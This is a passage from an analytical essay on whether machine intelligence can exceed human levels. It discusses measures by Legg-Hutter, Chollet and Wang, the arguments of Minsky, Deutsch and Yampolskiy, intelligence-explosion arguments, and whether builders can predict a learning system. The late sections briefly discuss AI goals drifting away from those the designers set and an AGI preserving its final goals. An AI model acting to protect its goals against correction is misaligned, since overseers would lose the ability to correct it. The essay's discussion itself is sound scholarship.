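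This answers Wang's objection only in part, because the environments in the measure wait for the agent to act. A machine that thinks for a century before each action gets the same score as one that takes the same actions in a second. We could fix this by timing each turn and treating a late action as no action. Slow machines would then lose reward in environments that punish inaction. With that change, the measure would rank real machines under real limits, and it could still rank some of them above people.

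Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They note that a computer can only approach the measure's true value in the limit, so they generated random programs in a very simple language, used these as environments, and averaged each agent's rewards over the sample. This makes the measure usable, but it requires choosing a language.

### Whether the scale depends on the choice of language

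The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the language a reference machine and argue that the choice makes little difference. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. They say this length is small for reasonable machines.

However, a small constant in K can change the weights a lot because K is an exponent. Ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024. In the example above, even three bits are enough to reverse the ranking. If another reference machine gave the first environment a complexity of 5 and the second 2, the generalist would score 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.125 and the specialist 0.003 + 0.25 = 0.253.

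Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score close to the minimum if we build it with one machine and score it with another. In one of their constructions, AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from a particular routine will end all reward forever. It keeps to the routine as long as the routine yields reasonable reward, so it never discovers that this belief is false. They concluded that the measure is subjective and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a reference machine.

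If these machines seem contrived, testers could agree on a plain, widely used language before they see any agents. That would prevent cheating, but it wouldn't make the choice objective, because there is no accepted mathematical criterion for a "natural" language.

Leike and Hutter also showed that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. An agent that did would rank higher no matter how the environments were weighted. For any agent, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. We therefore have to decide which environments matter before we can call one agent more intelligent than another.

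The appeal to simplicity has also been criticized. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on making decisions with missing data, welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the razor as a reason for the weights. This seems a fair complaint about a universal measure, because an agent that bets on simple explanations will do well where the world is simple, and we have to find out whether it is.

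These objections seriously weaken the claim that Υ is *the* scale of intelligence, but they weaken the idea of higher degrees of intelligence much less. Once we choose a set of environments we care about, such as those people live and work in, agents can still do better or worse in them, and the mathematics doesn't imply that people are near the top.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

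Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. A developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high level tells us little about the system that reached it. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. Leaving out some details, his formula amounts to

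intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before learning, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when test situations differ greatly from those in training.

Suppose that three systems reach full skill, 1, at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.2 and needs 0.1 of experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The second has the same priors but needs 0.4 of experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The third has the whole solution built in by its programmer, so it has priors of 1.0, needs no experience and scores 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. A capability definition rates all three equally on this task, just as it rates a chess master who trained for one year the same as an equally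 skilled one who trained for ten.

Chollet's ratio improves on S′(t), Wang's rate of learning, in one respect. Faster hardware can raise S′(t) but not the ratio, because the system still needs as much experience for each skill. However, the ratio doesn't account for how much computing a system uses, so two systems that learn equally well from the same examples get the same score even if one uses a laptop and the other a data centre.

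_What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025), a survey, traces Chollet's definition back to Legg and Hutter's and finds the same weakness in both. Both treat intelligence as a property of software, which acts on the world through an interpreter, so the result depends on the interpreter. Chollet also uses program length to measure priors, experience and difficulty. But he doesn't claim his measure is universal. He ties intelligence to a range of tasks and says we should compare general AI with people, with both starting from similar built-in knowledge.

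In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker likes the definition but doubts that it covers everything people mean by intelligence. People probably hesitate over cases like a novelist who learns slowly and then writes a masterpiece. The dialogue does accept that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself.

The ratio has no ceiling at the human level, although individual tasks can have a ceiling. Suppose a player has to identify one of 1,024 equally likely words by asking yes-or-no questions. No strategy can guarantee success in fewer than ten questions. Someone who asks carelessly might need fifteen, so a machine could improve on that by at most a third. It is much harder to say how much room for improvement there is in learning physics or running a company.

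### ARC-AGI-3 and the human yardstick

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, and memorised answers don't help much. The best models now score close to the maximum. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle.

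The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the puzzles with short games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People were able to solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a system needs to complete each level compared with a human baseline. A system that takes far more actions than the baseline gets little credit for the level, and one that never finishes it gets none.

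This is a reasonable translation of Chollet's idea, since every action in an unfamiliar game is a piece of experience, but it covers only part of his formula. The score doesn't adjust for what a model learned before the game began, which for a large language model is an enormous amount. Two systems with the same score may therefore differ greatly in intelligence by his definition.

The total also stops at 100%. A machine that matches the human baseline on every level and one that needs half as many actions both score 100%, so the test can't register superintelligence. This limit comes from the scoring, not from Chollet's definition. If the foundation reported the ratio of human actions to machine actions, the second machine would score 2.

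A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and manages what the model keeps in view. Suppose that one model took the test twice:

- On a harness that is the same for every company's models, it scored 60%.
- On a harness with extra features for keeping notes, which the model's developer had designed, it scored 95%.

The model is the same, so the difference wouldn't be progress over time. Which figure describes it better depends on what we count as part of the system. A general way of keeping notes is arguably part of the system, as memory is part of a person. If the developer had designed the features around these games, the features would count as priors, and the system would score lower under Chollet's formula.

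The lower figure would put this model well below the human baseline, but the higher one would put it near the top of the scale, and we would then need a different test to find out how much further it could go. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the further doubt that, whatever the harness, a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class and not general intelligence. For example, a system that learns new games quickly may be much slower to learn how a hospital works.

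### Where Legg, Chollet and Wang disagree

Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"*, published Wang's response alongside the commentaries by Legg and Chollet.

Legg and Hutter agree with Wang that bad luck doesn't make an agent less intelligent. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, and after a dozen rounds an intelligent player will always say yes. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but yes was still the more intelligent answer. Wang would likewise say that the delivery driver chose intelligently when she took her usual bridge on the day it was closed.

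Legg and Wang disagree about whether intelligence requires working with scarce resources. Legg would call a machine extremely intelligent if it had plenty of computing power and achieved its goals in every environment, while Wang might not call it intelligent at all. They would agree about what the machine could do and that its builders understood it, so much of their dispute is about the word "intelligence". Legg's usage has the advantage that adding memory to a machine doesn't make it less intelligent.

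Chollet and Wang both separate intelligence from skill. Wang classes Chollet's measure and his own as measures of the general ability to learn, and describes Legg and Hutter's as covering all problems. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), which proposes a test of general intelligence, accepts Chollet's view that an intelligent agent should cope with situations that neither it nor its designers foresaw. But it prefers Wang's sense of "adapt", which includes coping with limited resources.

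Success matters more to Chollet than to Wang, who counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation. A system that tries hard but acquires no skill scores zero on Chollet's measure. This measure lets us rank learners, which Wang's one-sentence definition does not. If we add such a standard to Wang's definition, it also allows higher degrees of intelligence, and a machine could reach a higher degree by drawing better lessons from less experience while still having too little knowledge and time.

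Wang accepts that intelligence is a matter of degree and that human intelligence isn't perfect. He needs his ceiling hypothesis, or some other reason to think that people already learn and decide nearly as well as any physical system could, to conclude that nothing could be much more intelligent than people. There is no such reason in Legg and Hutter's definition, in Chollet's, or in the bare idea that intelligence follows a principle.

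## Whether there are levels of thinking above the human one

If people already think nearly as well as anything could, the reason must be a fact about minds in general. Marvin Minsky argued that any intelligence will use much the same methods as ours, and the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything that any mind can.

### Minsky's aliens

Minsky (1985) argued in the chapter *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (also known as *Why Intelligent Aliens Will Be Intelligible*) that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because the aliens would think in ways similar to ours. He gave two reasons, which he called economics and sparseness.

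The economic argument starts from the limits on space, time and materials that every problem-solver faces. A brain can't have separate machinery for every situation, so it gains a lot by dividing situations into parts and applying the same machinery to each. Minsky imagines a scene with 50 features, which have about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets. A mind that stored only whole scenes would hardly ever meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. Grouping features into objects lets a mind recognise a dog on a street it has never seen. Minsky expects aliens to need goals and causes for similar reasons, along with memory, planning and some self-awareness.

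This is close to Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, but Minsky adds that such limits push different minds towards the same solutions.

The sparseness argument is that some ideas have no near neighbours. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, the rule-following devices that Alan Turing described in 1936 as a model of computation. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most of the others repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting were all, in effect, counting, because they kept making a string of symbols one longer. A different way of counting would appear only among much more complicated machines, so a mind that tries simple ideas first will find our way first. Arithmetic also can't be changed slightly. If 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and once we have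 made everything consistent again, we have only renamed the numbers.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, when beings still worry about survival and controlling their surroundings. He also thought sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, because they have many alternatives. We can't learn much about such ideas from a few thousand tiny machines.

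Even if Minsky was right that other minds would use the same devices as ours, two minds can differ enormously in how well they use them. Minsky wrote that "speed is what distinguishes intelligence". He estimated that evolution spent a trillion bird-years discovering how to fly, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. If the figure was 500, people were two billion times as fast as evolution. A machine that much faster than us at making discoveries could still think in terms of objects, causes and goals. Minsky's argument therefore supports Wang's expectation that other minds will resemble ours in mechanism, but not his hypothesis that intelligence has an upper bound just above the human level.

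### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers. He is replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. A forum discussion, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, quotes the reply at length. Deutsch thinks Rees must mean one of two things:

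- Our brains are too slow or have too little memory. Computers can then make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
- We lack something that no added equipment could supply. Deutsch considers this equivalent to claiming that the world can't be explained, and compares it to an appeal to the supernatural.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AI would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch answered that the brain is Turing-complete, which means that it can run any program given enough time and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He applies the same reasoning to specialised brain parts. If an alien had a module for some concept that we can't form, the module would still be a type of computer, so an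 engineer could build an artificial one and connect it to a human brain.

The argument about hardware is strong, but understanding also requires the right software. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, because we don't use all of our memory. So in his view, apes differ from us mainly in their program. If so, universal hardware isn't enough to let an ape understand quantum theory, and we can ask whether some other program could surpass ours as ours surpasses the ape's. The existence of such a program wouldn't make the world supernatural, since quantum theory was just as natural before there was anyone to understand it.

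Deutsch thinks there is no level above the human one, because explanation is universal in the way that computation is. Once a computer can run every program, no other computer can run more, and he thinks our ancestors made a similar jump when they became able to create explanations. He may be right, but computer scientists can prove their result because they have an exact definition of a program, and nobody has a comparable definition of an explanation. In the book, Deutsch calls it a "guess" that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us, and he only tentatively assumes that attributes such as consciousness arrive in the same jump.

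The lack of counterexamples does little to support his view. As a commenter in the forum discussion points out, if there is something no human can think of, we can't give it as an example. We could at most notice that we were confused.

### What more time and memory can do

Even if Deutsch is right that people can in principle follow any explanation, they need enough time and memory to do it. The table shows how long it takes to work through a derivation of a given length at two speeds.

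| Steps | One step a second | A billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 12 days | a thousandth of a second |
| 1 billion | about 32 years | 1 second |
| 1 trillion | about 32,000 years | about 17 minutes |

The first column assumes a person who never sleeps. If she worked eight hours a day, a billion steps would take her about 95 years, and she would forget the beginning long before the end. She and the machine follow the same rules and could in principle reach the same conclusion, but only the machine will finish.

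Many long derivations have shortcuts, which supports Deutsch's position. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion takes almost a billion additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer in three operations. A child can understand why the formula works, so a slow mind with a good explanation can reach an answer sooner than a fast mind without one. The difference in speed becomes a lasting difference in understanding only when there is no shortcut or the slower mind can't find it.

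Deutsch concedes that even universal machines have practical limits. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible trips. For 20 cities, a computer that checks a billion trips a second needs about two years. For 30 cities it needs 140 trillion years, about 10,000 times the age of the universe. A faster method, which stores and reuses the best routes through smaller groups of cities, takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 30 cities that is just under a trillion steps, or about 16 minutes at a billion steps a second. A person working by hand at one step a second would need over 30,000 years.

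The method matters far more here than the speed. People discovered the method and can understand it, but they need a machine to use it on 30 cities. Better equipment can also lead to better methods, because a mind that can test a million ideas in an afternoon is more likely to find the one that works.

Deutsch would reply that we should improve our own equipment. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily, and nobody can do it at present. A commenter in the forum discussion grants that a version of himself with seamless brain extensions could come to understand anything, but says this future self couldn't explain it to him, any more than he could explain to his kindergarten-age self how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors. Deutsch's claim is about what people could become, so it doesn't imply that people as they are now can keep up with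 a machine that has already been through the same improvements.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, summarises.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours. The outside world would seem very slow to it, so it might prefer to live in a simulated world or in a very small body.

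A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best on tasks that its members can divide up and work on in parallel. A thousand people can check a thousand invoices in the time one person takes to check one, but they can't speed up a thousand-step calculation in the same way if each step depends on the previous result. Adding members or organising them better improves the collective's performance.

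A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, but it isn't necessarily faster or better at everything else.

The first two forms need no new principles of thought. A thousand copies of a person's mind, run at a thousand times normal speed, would each still think as she does. Wang could accept both forms and describe them as a higher score with the same mechanism. Only the third might involve a superintelligence by mechanism, and it may not, since a mind could be qualitatively better because it has a much larger working memory. Someone who could hold seven thousand items in mind instead of seven might follow the same rules of inference and still see at once how a whole legal code fits together.

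Deutsch's argument suggests that quality reduces to speed, because a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of a better mind's program. But she might not understand what she was computing, so carrying out the steps of a better mind is not the same as having one. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a clerk who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Any understanding would belong to the program that the clerk was running.

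### The comparison with animals

People who infer higher levels from our lead over mice and chimpanzees face Wang's objection that this mixes object-level gains with meta-level ones.

Comparing a physicist with a chimpanzee mixes differences in innate ability to learn with differences in inherited knowledge. The physicist's teachers taught her what thousands of people had worked out over centuries. Bostrom tries to remove this advantage by pointing to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who don't study physics but still have skills far beyond those of other apes. These bands also inherit knowledge from their ancestors. But chimpanzees live in groups and learn from one another too, and their knowledge hasn't built up in the same way, so some of the difference must lie in the innate ability to learn.

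A weaker form of the analogy therefore survives Wang's objection. At least once, a meta-level change made a very large difference to what a species could do. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* attributes such changes to evolution and reserves the word "intelligence" for what an individual learns.

But we can't tell from one such change whether there will be another. If Deutsch is right about the jump to universality, the range of things we can explain is already as wide as it can be, but we could still be far from the limit in how quickly and reliably we explain them.

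Evolution also gives us some reason to doubt that human thinking is the highest level. Our brains evolved from living cells, had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Our ancestors also had no need for quantum physics, so there was no selection for the ability to do it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible mechanism fit within those limits. This is a stronger argument against a ceiling on performance than against Wang's ceiling on mechanism, because a bigger and faster brain might still run on the same principles.

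### Whether humans are general intelligences

Deutsch thinks people can understand everything, but in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that humans aren't even general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, humans aren't general if a machine can learn even one task that no human can.

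His examples include recognising passwords from the sound of typing, estimating what a face looks like from a recording of the voice, and predicting whether people smoke from pictures of their retinas. Existing programs can do these things to some extent. He also borrows a thought experiment from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the roughly one million fibres in a baby's optic nerve and reconnects them in random order. The visual cortex still receives all the information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. The scrambling wouldn't affect a program that didn't rely on this.

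Yampolskiy quotes another example from Chollet. People are quite good at finding short routes through a set of cities, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. Because the two problems look similar in form, the difference suggests that people solve the first partly with built-in visual abilities that don't transfer to the second.

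Yampolskiy also proposes a way to show that a task is impossible for humans. We estimate how fast an average person learns the task and check whether 120 years, a very generous lifespan, would be enough. At one step a second without sleep, 120 years allows about 3.8 billion steps. No unaided human could finish a learning task that takes ten billion steps, while a computer running a billion steps a second would finish it in ten seconds.

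The word "unaided" is important here, because Deutsch can accept every example and still say that people learned to read smoking habits from retinas by building a computer that does it. He is concerned with what people can explain, while Yampolskiy is concerned with what a brain can learn to do by itself. A researcher can understand that the retina contains traces of smoking, and how a network learned to detect them, without being able to see them herself. Similarly, we don't conclude from bats' ability to navigate by echoes that they understand more than we do.

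This removes much, but not all, of the apparent contradiction. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who noted that dogs can smell odours we can't and asked why it should surprise us that there might be thoughts we can't think. Deutsch has to deny that any explanation is beyond us, and the examples don't show whether he is right. But they do show that our built-in mechanisms suit some types of problem and not others, so a mind built differently could easily do much of what we find hard.

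Yampolskiy's definition of generality is also very strict. If general means able to learn anything that any other agent can learn, a finite machine probably won't qualify either, since a bigger machine could learn something that doesn't fit in the smaller one's memory. He equates AGI in this sense with superintelligence and infers that the transition from AGI to superintelligence must be immediate. This conclusion follows from his definitions, so it doesn't help predict how long it will take to get from a machine that matches people to one that far exceeds them.

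### Whether better machines would build still better ones

An intelligence explosion would be the most dramatic way to reach a higher level. It would need what Wang calls an R-type system, whose score and rate of learning both grow exponentially.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument for an explosion its clearest form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses AI for a machine of at least human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues in three steps:

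1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that no disaster, deliberate decision or other obstacle prevents it. The second step also depends on building AI by a method that people can extend. If engineers train a human-level machine, they can train a bigger one, but if they create a working mind by scanning a human brain, they might not know how to improve it. The third step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

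He saw that the word "intelligence" might cause trouble, so he also gave a version of the argument without it. This version needs only a capacity that helps a system create successors with more of that capacity, as long as other abilities we care about increase along with it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Wang's definition. The capacity could be programming skill, which Wang would put at the object level, and the machines could still become far more capable than people.

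Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. When someone doubles the speed of a computer that runs a society of simulated minds and their whole world, the inhabitants notice nothing unusual inside that world, because their clocks speed up along with their thoughts. If they look out, they see our world slow down. We see them produce ideas and learn twice as fast, although their rate of learning is unchanged when measured by their own clocks.

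Whether improvement speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose each doubling of machines' research ability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes k times as much research. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last, so improvement speeds up if k is less than 2.

| k | Years for each of the first four doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
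| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Endless doublings within four years, on paper |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Each doubling is slower |

Machines build better machines in all three cases, but only the first is an explosion. Physical limits would eventually stop the explosion, though perhaps only after many doublings. Under the proportionality thesis, better designers get more done, but the work may not stay equally hard.

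Chollet argued in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that it gets much harder. Science already improves itself by producing computers and methods that help scientists, and the number of researchers has grown enormously. Yet he judged that progress has been roughly linear, and his explanation was that the easy discoveries come first and larger groups find it harder to coordinate. That would put k well above 2. He also argued that a brain's achievements depend heavily on its body, surroundings and culture, so a better brain alone wouldn't accomplish much more.

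These are good reasons to doubt that one machine will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. The evidence from the history of science is weaker than it looks, however, because without an agreed unit of discovery we cannot firmly tell whether progress is linear or exponential. Someone can also reject an intelligence explosion and still expect levels of thinking above the human one. Chollet himself wrote two years later, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that there is no a priori reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound.

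Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, doubts that there is room for a singularity. He defines an ideal, such as always choosing the best action given one's perceptions, memories and goals, and treats human intelligence as an approximation to it. A singularity would require superhuman machines to keep building better ones, with a percentage gain that never falls from one generation to the next. He isn't convinced that there is enough room between human intelligence and the ideal for more than a few such generations.

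The room for improvement above human thinking depends on how close people already are to the ideal. If people achieve 80% of it and each generation improves by 10%, the next two generations score 88% and 96.8%, and a third improvement would exceed the maximum. If people achieve 1%, there is room for 48 generations. Rosenbloom doesn't say which figure is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured it. The answer probably varies a lot between tasks. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, but they play chess far below the level of the best programs.

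### Evidence from AI research in 2026

AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, which provides some evidence about this feedback. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but such a large rise in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

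Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, which is consistent with Claude doing 26% of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to take over at least half of the work, and for a tenfold increase it would need 90%. A large rise in the share can therefore have a modest effect at first and a much greater one later. But this calculation assumes that the remaining tasks don't get harder, and half a year of data from one company isn't enough to determine the value of k.

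The figures come closer to the evidence that Wang and his co-authors found lacking in 2018, since they concern AI systems that contribute to their own successors. But they describe a company in which people and machines work together, with more chips and money arriving all the time, rather than a single system that improves itself.

Anthropic's figures for the share of code and the share of research also measure object-level performance, since both are parts of S(t), the score for problems that a system can solve. If Claude helps to find a better training method, the next model may have different learning rules, which would be a meta-level gain. Wang allows for such improvements. A training method that engineers can write down and compare with the old one improves a known type of mechanism, and nothing in Anthropic's figures suggests a fundamentally different type.

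Measures of a laboratory's pace couldn't reveal a level of thinking above the human one. If one laboratory doubled its pace by buying computers and another did so because its model had begun to think by new principles, both would report the same speedup. Only someone who examined how the second laboratory's model turns experience into behaviour could tell the difference.

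## Whether knowing the principles means understanding the system

Wang expects the builders of an intelligent machine to know how it turns experience into behaviour, because they must work out the principles before they can program them. He infers that they will still understand the machine however much it learns to do. Whether this follows depends on what it takes to understand a machine.

### Four kinds of understanding

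A dog trainer knows how rewards shape behaviour. She may still not know that one of her dogs sits when it hears the treat bag and ignores the word "sit". She may also have no idea why it barked at the postman on Tuesday, or whether it will chase the next squirrel. We can likewise understand four different things about a machine:

- its general rules, by which it learns, reasons and chooses what to do
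- what it has learned
- why it did a given thing
- what it will do next.

People can often predict something without being able to explain it, or the reverse. Neighbours may predict that a dog will bark at the postman without knowing why. A geologist can explain an earthquake in detail after it happens, but couldn't have predicted the day.

Wang's argument shows only that builders must understand the machine's general rules, since they have to program them. They don't have to know what the machine will go on to learn, which is much of the reason to build a machine that learns.

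### What the design of NARS leaves open

*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* claims in its abstract that the behaviour of an AGI will be "understandable and predictable in principle", but later says that knowing the design of NARS is not enough to predict accurately how it will process a task. Each task changes the system's memory irreversibly, and the memory isn't reset afterwards. If a user asks the same question twice, NARS may repeat its earlier answer without working it out again, or it may find a new solution because the tasks in between made some concept easier to reach.

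Suppose that NARS can answer a question only by using one particular belief, and that the belief's priority gives it a 20% chance of selection in each cycle. If priorities stay fixed, the chance that NARS selects it within five cycles is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If an earlier task had raised the belief's chance to 50% per cycle, the figure would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Someone who knows only the design can't tell which figure applies, because the priorities come from experience. Someone who has also inspected the memory can calculate the chance, but still can't predict whether NARS will select the belief within five cycles.

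This matters less for routine work. Wang and his co-authors note that the processing of familiar problems usually becomes stable, so an experienced user could probably predict much of what NARS does from day to day. Its behavior on new problems is harder to predict, and Wang thinks those are the problems we need intelligence for.

The claim in the abstract can still be true if we read "in principle" generously. The paper mentions an omniscient observer, for whom all the relevant factors together predetermine every decision. This observer would have to know the design, the system's whole history and the result of every random selection. In practice, the closest anyone could come is to run an exact copy of NARS with the same history and see what it does. This might give the right prediction, but the person running the copy would understand NARS no better than before.

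Wang and his co-authors also want to credit NARS with its solutions. They are answering an objection, which Alan Turing named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that computers only do what their programmers tell them to. They reply that what NARS does also depends on its experience. This is a good answer to Lovelace, but it makes it harder to argue that knowing the rules means understanding the system, because the more a solution depends on the machine's experience, the less the designers know about it just from having designed the machine.

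NARS has one advantage, which is that a designer can open its memory and read its beliefs. Each is a sentence in a formal language, with two numbers that record the evidence. But reading a million beliefs at five seconds each would take her about 174 eight-hour days, and many of them would change in that time. Reading them one at a time also wouldn't show her what follows from them together, since a million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs. The labels may also be misleading, since the meaning of "bird" in NARS can shift with the system's attention.

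The designer can also investigate why NARS did something by logging every step. Wang accepts that someone can record how the system handled a problem, but thinks the record contributes nothing, because the same process may never happen again. That seems too dismissive. Air accident investigators write detailed reports on crashes that will never recur in exactly the same way, and others learn from them. A bigger difficulty is that even a very long log might not contain anything we would call a reason. According to *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, what NARS does usually results from many competing goals together. An explanation like "it did that to save time" will therefore often be an oversimplification.

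Asking NARS to explain itself would help only partly, because it registers only its more significant internal events as experiences and has no beliefs about the rest. Wang and his co-authors also say NARS can have intuitions, which they describe as beliefs whose source is too complicated or vague for the system to recall.

### A chess engine

NARS is hard to predict partly because it keeps changing. A conventional chess engine doesn't learn during a game, and its programmers know exactly how it chooses a move. It looks at possible moves, replies and so on to a certain depth, scores each final position, and assumes that both sides will choose what is best for them.

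Suppose the engine is considering moves A and B. After A, the opponent can choose between replies that leave the engine with a score of 3 or −5. After B, the scores are 1 or 0. The opponent would choose −5 after A and 0 after B, so the engine plays B. A child can follow this reasoning, but with 30 legal moves on each turn, looking three moves ahead for each side leads to 30⁶ = 729 million final positions. Examining one per second would take about 23 years. Real engines skip many of these positions but still examine far more than a person can.

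A player weaker than the engine can't foresee all its moves by her own thinking, because if she could, she could play them herself and would be as strong as the engine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, calls this type of uncertainty "Vingean", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to portray characters more intelligent than their author.

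Yudkowsky argues that we can be very sure of the result even when we are very unsure of the moves, as when a casual player expects the chess engine Fritz to win. For predicting the result, knowing the engine's goal and strength is more useful than knowing how it searches.

Muehlhauser reasoned the same way in his exchange with Wang. He agreed that nobody can predict exactly what an adaptive system will do. But he thought that if we know its final goals, and it has plenty of knowledge and resources, we can predict with some confidence that it will achieve them. His example was a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes. We can't predict which buttons it will press, but we can be fairly sure that it will finish in time.

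### When the goals change

This way of predicting works much less well for NARS. Its design doesn't include any particular goal. The designer or the users supply the original goals, and NARS derives further goals from them using its beliefs. Because it works with insufficient knowledge and resources, it treats each derived goal independently of its "parent" goal. Wang and his co-authors say that a derived goal may therefore become more influential than its parent and can even suppress it.

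Something similar happens to people. A woman starts saving money so that she can travel, but after some years she cares so much about her savings that she won't spend any of them on a trip. Someone who knew only her original goal would wrongly expect her to travel.

A designer who knows how NARS derives goals will know that this can happen, but not which goals will take over, because that depends on what the system comes to believe. Wang told Muehlhauser that designers could fully control the derived goals only if they also fully controlled the system's experience, which he considered practically impossible.

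Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AGI would have a reason to preserve its final goals, citing Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. But having a reason to protect its goals doesn't mean the agent will succeed. The woman with the savings, for example, never decided to give up travelling. Engineers could keep a machine's final goals in a part of the program that learning can't alter, as they do with the rules of a chess engine, and Muehlhauser's prediction would then be much more likely to be correct. But NARS doesn't protect its original goals in this way.

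So although a chess engine plays better than any human, its behaviour is in one important respect easier to predict than that of NARS. Wang wouldn't regard this as a defect in NARS. He told Muehlhauser that a system with goals, knowledge and resources that were all fixed wouldn't be intelligent, and would be just like today's ordinary computers. By his account, the openness that makes a machine intelligent also makes it harder to predict, even for builders who know all its rules.

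### A program with three rules

Much simpler programs than NARS can also be unpredictable in the long run. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, each square of an endless grid is either alive or dead. The whole grid changes at once, according to three rules:

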